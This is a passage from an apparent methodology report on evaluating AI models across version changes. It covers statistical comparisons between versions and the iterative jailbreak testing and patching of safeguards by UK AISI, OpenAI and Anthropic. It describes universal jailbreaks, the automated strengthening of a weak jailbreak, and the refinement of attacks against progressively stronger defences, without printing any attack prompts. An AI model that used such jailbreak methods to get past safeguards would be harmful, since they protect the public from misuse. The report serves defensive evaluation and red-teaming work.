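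Their prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors because the protected environment they chose didn't support GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, excluding the cost of the protection itself. At the prices in the paper, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment and $0.12 on a GPU, a ratio of about 48 to 1.

Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown on protected NVIDIA GPUs of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Even so, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September that none of four major vendors (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered attestation through its model interface. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, since the technology exists, and thinks they could comply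 with a legal requirement within two to three years. Zero-knowledge proofs would prove mathematically which model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but they are much further from practical use because they take far too much computation for large models.

Attestation would cover only what runs inside the protected environment. If the filters, the router or the account checks ran elsewhere, the provider could change them without affecting the signed record. The tester would also have to trust the chip maker, and trust that the provider had set the system up honestly. Any change to the attested software gives a new code, so routine maintenance could produce as many alarms as OpenAI's system_fingerprint did, unless the provider kept a log explaining each new code.

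## Analysing scores when the version changed midway

If a probe or a change log shows that the model changed partway through a test, the tester has scores from two versions. Averaging them all usually gives a figure that describes neither version, though it keeps the planned sample size. The tester can keep most of the work already done by scoring the versions separately and running some of the tasks on both.

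### Pooling two versions

In this invented example, a tester plans to run 200 hacking tasks once each. Version A attempts the first 120 and solves 60, or 50%. The developer then switches to version B, which attempts the other 80 and solves 52, or 65%. Pooling all the runs gives 112 solved out of 200, or 56%.

That figure depends partly on when the developer switched versions. With the same two success rates, the pooled score would have been 62% if the switch had come after 40 tasks and 53% if it had come after 160. Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For the pooled score, it runs from 49% to 63%, which excludes B's score of 65%.

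Scored separately, A's interval is 41% to 59% and B's is 55% to 75%. To compare the two, the tester needs the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one test to the next:

standard error = √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 120 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.07

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 15-point difference, from about 1 to 29 points, so B could be slightly or much better than A.

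Even this wide interval assumes that both versions faced equally hard tasks. If a tester leaves the harder tasks until later, perhaps because they take longer to set up, B gets most of them. The difference in scores is then confounded, because it mixes the effect of the version with the effect of the tasks. The table shows two invented breakdowns in which A scores 60 out of 120 and B scores 52 out of 80.

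| Order of tasks | A, easy tasks | A, hard tasks | B, easy tasks | B, hard tasks | Real change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder ones later | 54 of 90 | 6 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 36 of 60 | Up 20 points on easy tasks, 40 on hard |
| Easier ones later | 42 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 49 of 70 | 3 of 10 | None |

More runs in the same order would not fix this. If the tester rated each task's difficulty in advance, it can compare the versions within each difficulty group. A statistical model can do something similar for the whole suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how such models can estimate each task's difficulty. But if no task ran on both versions, the tester can't use a statistical model to tell whether B is good or its tasks were easy without assuming that the two sets of tasks were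 similar.

### Running the same tasks on both versions

A bridging test solves the difficulty problem by giving both versions the same tasks. The tester in the first example spent 80 runs on B. It could have spent them on 80 of the tasks that A had already attempted, with these invented results:

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved | 36 | 4 |
| A failed | 16 | 24 |

A solved 40 of the 80 tasks and B solved 52, so the difference is again 15 points. The results are now paired, because each task has a result from each version. Both versions had the same result on 60 tasks, so those tasks don't affect the difference. The other 20 are discordant, meaning that only one version solved the task.

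Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance of a paired difference from the discordant share (here 20 of 80, or 0.25) and the difference itself:

standard error = √((0.25 − 0.15²) ÷ 80) ≈ 0.053

The interval is 15 ± 10.5 points, or about 4 to 26 after rounding outwards. It is narrower than before, although B had the same number of runs and the comparison uses only 80 of A's results. However, the tester has now tried only 120 different tasks instead of 200.

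McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the discordant tasks favour one version by more than chance. If A and B were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. In 20 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, happens about 1.2% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that B is better. A quicker version of the test uses (16 − 4)² ÷ (16 + 4) = 7.2, which exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

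The quick and exact versions of the test can disagree near the threshold. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a comparison of two models on 10,042 questions in which the quick test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test 5.4%. Kotawala also found that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, a formula that ignored the pairing typically required 2.15 times as many questions as one that accounted for it.

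Some discordant results are noise. Kübler and colleagues reran a small Llama model four times in ways that should have made no difference, such as on other hardware, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers flipped between right and wrong. Noise matters most when the tester wants to know which tasks changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model using one run per question and then ten. The single runs missed 42% of the questions on which the success rate had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were unreliable.

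Changes on individual tasks can matter more than the change in the average score. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. Between the first two models, the score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under scoring that tolerated formatting errors. The drop came mostly from formatting errors, but a tester who saw only the strict score might think the model had become less capable.

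*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) warns that an average can erase differences that a later claim depends on. For example, a new checkpoint might have the same average score as the old one but do worse on routine hacking tasks and better on the most dangerous ones. Publishing the four counts in the bridging table, with a list of the discordant tasks, would let readers notice this.

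The tester can choose the bridging tasks at random from those A attempted, or favour tasks whose results are likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and dropped those it always or never got right. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% to 89% of the questions that flipped in two later comparisons. But a score on the remaining questions no longer estimates the score on the full set.

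Choosing tasks because A failed them once is a mistake. A would solve some of them on a second try, so B would appear better even if nothing had changed.

Both versions need the same scoring rules. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whether they should also get the same prompts depends on what the test is meant to measure. Keeping the prompts fixed isolates the effect of the new version. But if the tester tuned the prompts for the old version, they may not show everything the new one can do, so a capability test may need new prompts.

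### How small real samples are

The invented bridging test had 80 tasks, more than some government tests have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gives UK AISI's results on expert-level cyber tasks, with their margins of error. In the first row, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. The second row gives the success rate for single attempts.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
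|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 90.5% ± 12.9 | 71.4% ± 19.8 |
| Single attempts | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 52.4% ± 19.2 |

The percentages and margins in the first row are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The scores differ by 19 points, and treating them as separate samples gives an interval from about −5 to 43. Pairing the results by task would still leave the difference uncertain. Even if GPT-5.5 solved every task that GPT-5.4 did, the models' results would differ on only four tasks, and a four-to-nothing split in either direction happens by chance one time in eight.

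These two models were released as separate products. Two checkpoints of the same model a week apart would probably differ less, so 21 tasks would be even less likely to reveal the difference.

Simulations of whole attacks give even smaller samples. GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated corporate network, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The best recorded result on that network, three successes in ten, is well within that interval. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved 5. The average success rates over repeated attempts, 26% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for GPT-5.4, are more informative.

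### Showing that a version has not got worse

UK AISI judged GPT-5.5's lead over other models on its narrow cyber tasks to be within the margin of error. The models may still differ in capability, because a small test can miss a large difference. In a hypothetical bridging test of 80 tasks, versions A and B each solve eight tasks that the other fails. The measured difference is zero and McNemar's test shows no significant difference, but B could still be about 8 points worse than A.

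To support a claim of sameness, the tester has to choose a margin, the largest difference that it would consider unimportant, and then show that the true difference is smaller. Suppose the tester wants to rule out a drop of more than 5 points. It expects 20% of tasks to be discordant and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out such a drop. It also wants an 80% chance of success if the versions are in fact equal. These figures are invented, but the formula is a standard one that Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses for paired tests:

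n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 495 paired tasks

The multipliers work as they did for probes, except that 1.645 replaces 1.96 because we are testing only for drops. The number of tasks needed is proportional to the discordant share, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

| Largest acceptable drop | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 687 tasks | 1,374 tasks | 2,061 tasks |
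| 5 points | 248 tasks | 495 tasks | 742 tasks |
| 10 points | 62 tasks | 124 tasks | 186 tasks |

The 20% assumption looks reasonable for a new checkpoint. Xu and Wu found that 12% to 24% of questions reliably changed between OpenAI's models, depending on the models and the benchmark. Singh's typical figure for compressed copies of a model, which should behave much like the original, was 12%.

The table's numbers all assume that the versions are equal. If B is really 2 points worse, only 3 points of the 5-point margin remain, and the tester needs about 1,370 tasks. Ruling out a change of more than 5 points in either direction also takes more tasks, about 685 at 20% discordance. Singh's tables use the shorter formula for this two-way test, so the chance of success is roughly 60% rather than the stated 80%.

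Testers can meet these requirements with automated question sets. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired items and a margin of 5 points, fixed in advance. One GPT-5.3 setup was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin, while the best GPT-4.1 setup would have needed a margin of 12 points. Few testers could run 495 simulated network attacks, so for long agent tasks they should usually report that a bridging test found no large change and include the interval.

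Two versions can also differ measurably and still be close enough to treat as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' performance on English and Korean puzzles, found a real difference between the languages for four models. None of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, well inside the paper's 10-point margin.

### Failures too rare to appear

Safety tests often look for something that almost never happens, such as an agent attacking a computer outside the test. In an invented example, a tester runs an agent 300 times and never sees this. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

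upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 300 runs the bound is about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut on the right the rule of three.

Suppose the developer changed the model after 240 of those runs. Only 60 runs used the final version, so the bound for that version is about 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the number of clean runs needed for a 1% bound, so the tester would need 239 more. The tester could count the earlier runs only by assuming that the change had no effect on this kind of failure. That assumption may be reasonable if the developer only fixed a display fault, but the tester should state it and publish the bounds with and without the earlier runs.

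A bridging test, which runs both versions on the same tasks, is little help when failures are rare. If neither version fails any of the tasks, the test shows no difference between them, even if the failure rate has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200.

The bound also holds only if the runs are roughly independent. If the 300 runs were ten repeats of 30 prompts, and the agent behaved almost identically each time, they would amount to little more than 30 runs, with a bound near 10%. Kaur adds that a failure rate depends on the method of testing as well as on the model. A clean result from ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform against a skilled attacker, and estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered requires other methods.

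When failures are very rare, even a large test that finds none provides little evidence about how rare they are. Kaur considers someone unsure whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate fall by only 23%.

### Planning for a change

The easiest protection is to run the tasks in random order. Each version then attempts a random sample of the suite no matter when the change happens, so the comparison in the first example would be fair, though imprecise. A tester that knows roughly how hard the tasks are can do better by shuffling them within blocks of, say, ten easy and ten hard tasks.

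If each task needs several attempts, the tester should run every task once before starting the second round. With 100 tasks and four attempts each, a version change after 200 runs then leaves two attempts at every task on each version, which provides a bridging test without any extra runs. A tester who finished all four attempts at one task before starting the next would have 50 tasks on the old version, 50 on the new one, and none on both.

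Over two weeks, Xu and Wu asked their questions in random order but finished testing one model before starting the next. A change in OpenAI's service during that time could look like a difference between the models. Alternating between versions avoids this problem if both are available at once.

The tester should save the configuration identifier and the version of its own scoring code with every run. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the rule for extracting the answer from the same text raised a model's mathematics score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

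The tester also needs to reserve enough of its budget for a bridging test. The amount depends on the smallest difference that would change the tester's conclusions. With 25% of tasks discordant, 80 tasks give about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference with 20% discordant takes about 620 tasks. Kotawala found that three of five common sample-size tools report the number for each of two separate groups, so a tester who simply scales that number down to allow for pairing ends up with half the tasks needed (515 instead of 1,028 in one case). If the model never changes, the tester can spend the reserve on more tasks or repeats.

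The tester should write down its analysis plan before seeing any results from the new version. Otherwise it could pool the scores, drop the old version or compare the two, depending on which gave the most convenient answer. A workable rule might be to report each version separately, treat the newer one as the main result if it has at least 80 runs, and use the exact form of McNemar's test on the bridging tasks. The plan should also include rules for scoring refusals and runs that were under way when the version changed.

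The plan should also include any margin that will be used to claim two versions perform the same. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. A margin calculated afterwards still has some value. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from its own data and calls them exclusion bounds, meaning that they rule out effects above a certain size but don't show that smaller effects are unimportant.

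## Testing safeguards while they are being patched

A mid-test version change is mostly a nuisance in a capability test, but in a safeguard test the tester's own work usually causes the change, since the developer repairs the flaws that the tester reports. A bridging test doesn't help much, because the developer has changed the system specifically to defeat the attacks used in that test. The tester has to find out whether the safeguards have improved in general or only against those attacks.

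### The repair loop

A round of testing begins when a tester finds a way past the safeguards. Testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, attack patterns that work across many harmful requests, because anyone who has one can reuse it with no new effort. The tester sends the developer the transcripts and the configuration identifier. The developer tries to reproduce the attack, decides how serious it is, and changes the system. The tester then attacks the changed system, and any success starts another round.

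UK AISI and OpenAI went through this loop repeatedly while working on biological misuse between May and August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the teams met roughly once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Different reports led OpenAI to fix the product's engineering, fix its policy enforcement, or train its classifiers further. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it let UK AISI find configuration faults that allowed harmful material through without triggering moderation.

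OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full moderation system became substantially stronger over those months. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but it would probably have banned an ordinary user who set off that many. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, since the judgement came from the people attacking the system. But OpenAI didn't report how many hours the testers spent or how many flags they set off in each round, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the attacks became.

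AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives some idea of how large such differences can be. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

### Patching an attack or redesigning the safeguards

While preparing models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also received models with different amounts of protection, from none to the full set, which let them develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The teams were in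 touch every day during critical phases.

Anthropic addressed some of the findings with ordinary patches, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness, not just block that attack. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the decision to the jailbreak's severity.

A redesign is more likely than a patch to stop attacks that nobody has reported yet. But it also puts earlier results out of date, including the good ones, because an attack that failed against the old design may work against the new one. The tester more or less has to start again, whereas after a small patch they can concentrate on the attacks closest to the change. Anthropic's account shows that the institutes' work had a large effect on the design, but not how much safer the new design was, because Anthropic published no figures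 from before and after the redesign.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

In April 2026, UK AISI and OpenAI went through a shorter cycle of testing and patching with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak also worked on multi-step tasks in which the model used tools, and OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response. The configuration fault ended the cycle before the last test.

More reassuringly, OpenAI also reported in the system card that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate campaigns by other outside experts. It reported a similar result for biology, where sustained attacks could get past the model's own refusals but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks.

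This result doesn't make up for the missing test. It covers only the separate campaigns, and OpenAI did not say whether the launch configuration also blocked UK AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI had used the campaigns to check successive versions of its safeguards, so it had a chance to block the counted attacks before launch. The result also excludes jailbreaks that were unverified or that OpenAI rated below high severity.

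The safeguard sections of OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not report a completed retest of GPT-5.5, and no title on AISI's blog had announced one by 25 November 2026. The two organisations may have retested the model privately.

They did test GPT-5.6 together, in several rounds. In every round up to its launch in July, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In the same card, OpenAI stated that it had mitigated everything the four private teams found, which on its own would make the safeguards look much stronger than UK AISI's findings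 suggest.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests by OpenAI, SecureBio and four private organisations, but no round with UK AISI. This may be partly because the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations that summer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September, it gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. UK AISI's warning may therefore apply to them too, although both models resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol even without filters.

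### Why blocking every reported attack proves little

Suppose a set of safeguards has 40 weaknesses and testers report attacks that exploit 15 of them. One developer adds a narrow rule against each reported attack, leaving 25 weaknesses open. Another developer works out what the attacks have in common and closes 32 weaknesses, including those 15, leaving 8 open. Both can truthfully say that they block every reported attack.

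The first developer has overfitted, meaning its fixes match the examples it saw too closely to work on others. The block rate is 100% in both cases, so it doesn't show the difference.

OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 shows how narrow such a result can be. The company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for the search and tested its best universal jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

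The fall from 10% to zero is an improvement, but OpenAI claimed it only "for this attack". UK AISI kept finding other universal jailbreaks for the same model. OpenAI's monitoring system, one layer of the safeguards, caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases in the company's own set of difficult examples.

A fix can block more than the attack that prompted it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree with Google's argument that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. To find out whether a particular fix blocks the whole class, the tester needs attacks that the developer didn't have when making it.

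OpenAI tried to measure this for Astra with a fixed set of hostile prompts. Half came from an attacking model that had not generated any of Astra's training data. Without filters, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The unfamiliar prompts make Astra's score more convincing, though a separate score for that half would have been more informative.

The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less fair, as OpenAI acknowledged. The attacking models were told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so the set of attacks was bound to be hard for those models to resist. Old attacks tend to exaggerate improvement because testers kept the ones that succeeded against the old system, and the developer has since worked on stopping them.

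### What a retest needs

A retest should start with the old attacks, because a repair can fail or a later change can undo it. Each attack needs repeated attempts. If one still works one time in ten, the tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). Running the same attacks on a frozen copy of the old version helps confirm that the harness still works.

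The tester should also try the old attacks with harmful requests that the developer has never seen. OpenAI supplied the requests that UK AISI used to test its GPT-5.5 jailbreak. A filter that recognised only those requests could appear to stop the jailbreak even if the jailbreak still worked with other requests.

Next, the tester should try variants of the old attacks, prepared without showing them to the developer. If the old attacks fail but the variants work, the fix was too narrow. A repair that only weakens an attack isn't enough either. CAISI and UK AISI built an automated system that improved a less effective jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into an effective universal one.

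People who haven't seen the fixes should then search for new attacks. Testers who devised the original attack may keep trying similar ideas, and those who know what the developer changed may focus on those changes. Newcomers are less likely to do either, but they need time to learn the system. OpenAI values its returning private teams partly because they already know its policies and safeguards.

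It is best to use both returning and new teams of testers. A returning team should get faster with practice, so if it needs more hours than last time, the safeguards have probably improved. A new team that takes longer than the previous one may just be less experienced.

Testers should record the hours to the first success and the hours of anyone who never succeeded. Suppose three testers each have up to 20 hours to attack the repaired safeguards. One succeeds after 6 hours, one succeeds after 14, and one uses all 20 without succeeding. That is 40 hours for two successes, or about 20 hours per success. Ignoring the unsuccessful tester would halve that figure and make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

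If all three had failed, they would have spent 60 hours without a success. The rule of three applies here too if the chance of success is about the same in every hour, so the result would still be compatible with an average of one success every 20 hours (60 ÷ 3). To support a claim that a jailbreak takes at least 60 hours on average, testers would need about 180 hours without finding one. Even if FAR.AI's team had found nothing in its 80 hours on GPT-5, the result would have supported a minimum average of only about 27 hours.

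The hours testers take to develop a jailbreak can be compared between rounds only if their access stays the same. For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the policies' exact wording, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time. Real attackers have none of this access and risk losing their accounts, so the same jailbreak would probably take them longer to develop.

A retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop every attack by blocking almost everything. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models, and acknowledged that the safeguards can hinder legitimate users. In SecureBio's tests of biology safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3%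 of harmless requests, down from 99%.

The cyber tests that OpenAI reported for Astra come fairly close to this plan.

| Test of Astra's cyber safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Previously reported jailbreaks | No qualifying exploits |
| Systematic variants of known attacks | No successful exploits |
| OpenAI's search for new techniques | More jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| Attacks by four private teams | No jailbreaks that met the criteria |

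The failure of the variants suggests that OpenAI's earlier repairs worked on more than the exact attacks that prompted them. But OpenAI would have missed the remaining jailbreaks if it had stopped there. The private teams' result depends partly on what counted as a jailbreak. An attack had to produce behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block, while leaving the model able to do the task. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system, which would make such results easier to compare.

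OpenAI was still testing its newest mitigations when it published the card. Repeated testing and patching tends to end this way, because each finding leads to a fix that nobody has attacked yet. A developer and a tester can avoid this by agreeing to run the last round of tests on the version meant for release and to record the findings before the developer changes anything. If the developer then makes another fix, the tester can list it as untested.

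### Estimating how many flaws remain

Even a careful search doesn't reveal how many flaws the testers missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also work with two teams of testers.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 flaws, which suggests that it finds about 60% of the flaws there are. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

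estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples puts the total at 19.4, with a 95% interval from 16 to about 25, so the teams may have missed anywhere from zero to about nine flaws.

The method works only if both teams attack the same version. If the developer fixes the first team's 12 flaws before the second team starts, eight flaws are left. The second team, which finds about half of the flaws present, finds four of them. The teams have then found no flaws in common, so the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

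Fixing only some of the flaws is worse in a way, because the formula still gives a plausible but wrong number. If the developer fixes 6 of the 12, about 3 of the 6 shared flaws survive. The second team then finds those 3 and 4 others, and the estimate becomes 12 × 7 ÷ 3 = 28, although there were originally only 20 flaws. A repair can also fix flaws that nobody has found, or create new ones.

The two teams should therefore work on the same frozen copy and keep their findings from each other until both have finished. The method would not have suited UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025, because OpenAI was changing the safeguards throughout.

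Capture-recapture also assumes that all the flaws are about equally hard to find. If some are much harder than others, the estimate is too low. In this invented example, the teams' totals are the same as before, but there are really 40 flaws.

| Type of flaw | Number | Found by first team | Found by second team | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Hard to find | 30 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
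| All | 40 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

The formula again gives 20, which implies that 4 flaws remain, but the real number is 24. Both teams found most of the easy flaws, and this large overlap makes it look as if little is left to find. The same thing can happen when two teams use similar techniques, which is likely if both have worked with the same developer for years.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Counting every combination separately would make the total almost meaningless. It makes more sense to count two attacks as one flaw if a single repair would stop both, though testers may have to guess whether it would until the developer makes the repair.

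Some flaws are almost certainly harder to find than others, so the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. If two teams have found 16 flaws, an estimate of 20 is a good reason to keep looking, but even an estimate of 16 wouldn't justify stopping, since harder flaws may remain.

### Helping the developer or judging the result

UK AISI has said its safeguard work is meant both to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. A tester who helps repair a system may not be the best judge of whether the repair is good enough.

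OpenAI argued in 2025 that ongoing collaborations can go deeper and achieve more than one-off tests before a release. Anthropic likewise found that outside teams uncovered more complex vulnerabilities when they had time to learn its systems. The results support both companies' views, since a single test probably could not have led to OpenAI's many repairs in the summer of 2025, and Anthropic probably could not have learned what to redesign from a pass-or-fail result alone.

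Shakeel Hashim argued for an independent judge of safeguards in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer. Hashim objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without confirmation from UK AISI that the repaired safeguards worked, so the developer alone decided whether they were good enough. Hashim described this as a private company "grading its own homework", but conceded that the safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and account bans gave some further protection.

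Hashim is right that OpenAI should have got the final version checked. UK AISI had already developed its attack, so rerunning it on a working copy would probably have taken less than the original six hours. The rerun would have shown whether OpenAI had stopped the attack that prompted the repair, though it would not have proved that the safeguards were robust.

Choosing the standard a judge should apply is harder. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round before launch, so a rule against releasing any model that the institute can jailbreak might prevent every release. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A judge could require that finding one take experts at least a set number of hours, with the testers' access specified in advance.

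A tester who has helped with the repairs may find it awkward to apply such a standard, since they may be judging fixes they suggested and may need the developer's goodwill to test the next model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even an established group like FAR.AI has limited influence. Developers listen to it but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria for severity and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. They also want an outside body to publish how many jailbreaks testers find in each model and how long the fixes take.

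Governments have sometimes influenced releases without a published standard. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government also shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to cyber tasks. A government can therefore judge a model when it wants to, but a developer can't prepare for a standard it learns about only after launch.

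An institute could do both jobs by giving them to different people. One team would work with the developer through the rounds of repair. Another, which had seen neither the attacks nor the fixes, would attack the release version for a fixed number of hours. The institute would then publish how many hours passed before the first successful attack, without describing the attack. This would take more staff and a few more days before launch. The institute wouldn't need a veto over the release, but a developer that went ahead after a bad result would have to explain its decision publicly.

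## Deciding whether results hold for the released version

By release day, a tester usually has results for a system that differs somewhat from the one customers get. The developer may have trained the model for another week, replaced a filter after the last successful attack, or added a system prompt that the tester never saw. The same change can leave a finding about the model's capabilities intact but invalidate one about its safeguards, so the tester has to decide separately whether each result still holds.

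### Comparing the tested and released systems

The tester first writes down the claims it wants to make about the released product, making each one specific enough to check. "The model is safe" is too vague, but "with its safeguards off, the model solves about 60% of these hacking tasks" can be checked. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French evaluation institute, INESIA, that testers with limited resources should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. The tester doesn't need to retest a claim that can't affect anyone's decision, even if the system has changed a lot.

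The tester then compares the tested and released configurations layer by layer and marks each layer as the same, different or unknown. The developer can probably settle some of the unknowns, but the tester should treat an unknown layer as changed until its status is known.

The product may also exist in several forms. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own API lacks this filtering. A jailbreak that works on one service may fail on the other, so a tester making claims about both needs to compare the tested version with each.

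The tester asks whether each difference could plausibly affect the claim. Reynolds argues that evidence about one system supports a claim about another only if the two match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence justifies the inference despite any mismatch. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because of how they were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. A developer who promises that a late change was minor is also inferring the system's behaviour from its design.

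Later changes to a model are more likely to overturn a finding that it can't do something than a finding that it can. If a tester has shown that a model can break into a simulated network, a little more training will seldom make that false. But one late improvement could overturn a finding that the model can't. Better tools and prompts could overturn it too, which is why OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-off measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound.

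The tester can accept an old result if the change could not plausibly affect it, or if the claim has a margin larger than any likely effect, as METR's conclusions about GPT-5 did. A bridging test makes sense when the change might have a small effect that the old tasks would reveal. The tester needs a full retest if the developer made the change to alter the thing being measured, or if a bridging test finds a difference larger than the margin set in advance. If there is no time for the test a claim needs, the tester should report the claim as unresolved.

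The tester should compare each new version with the last one they tested in full. Suppose a developer makes five updates, each of which lowers the refusal rate by 2 points, and the tester's margin is 5 points. If the tester compares each update only with the version just before it, all five pass, even though the refusal rate has fallen by 10 points.

### Three late changes

In this invented example, a tester has three results for a model that a developer is about to release. The table gives the decision for each result after each of three late changes.

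| Late change | Solves 60% of hacking tasks, safeguards reduced | Refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, filters off | Experts need about 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New output filter | Accept | Accept | Retest in full |
| Rewritten system prompt | Accept, if the test used the tester's own prompt | Bridging test | Bridging test, then perhaps a full retest |
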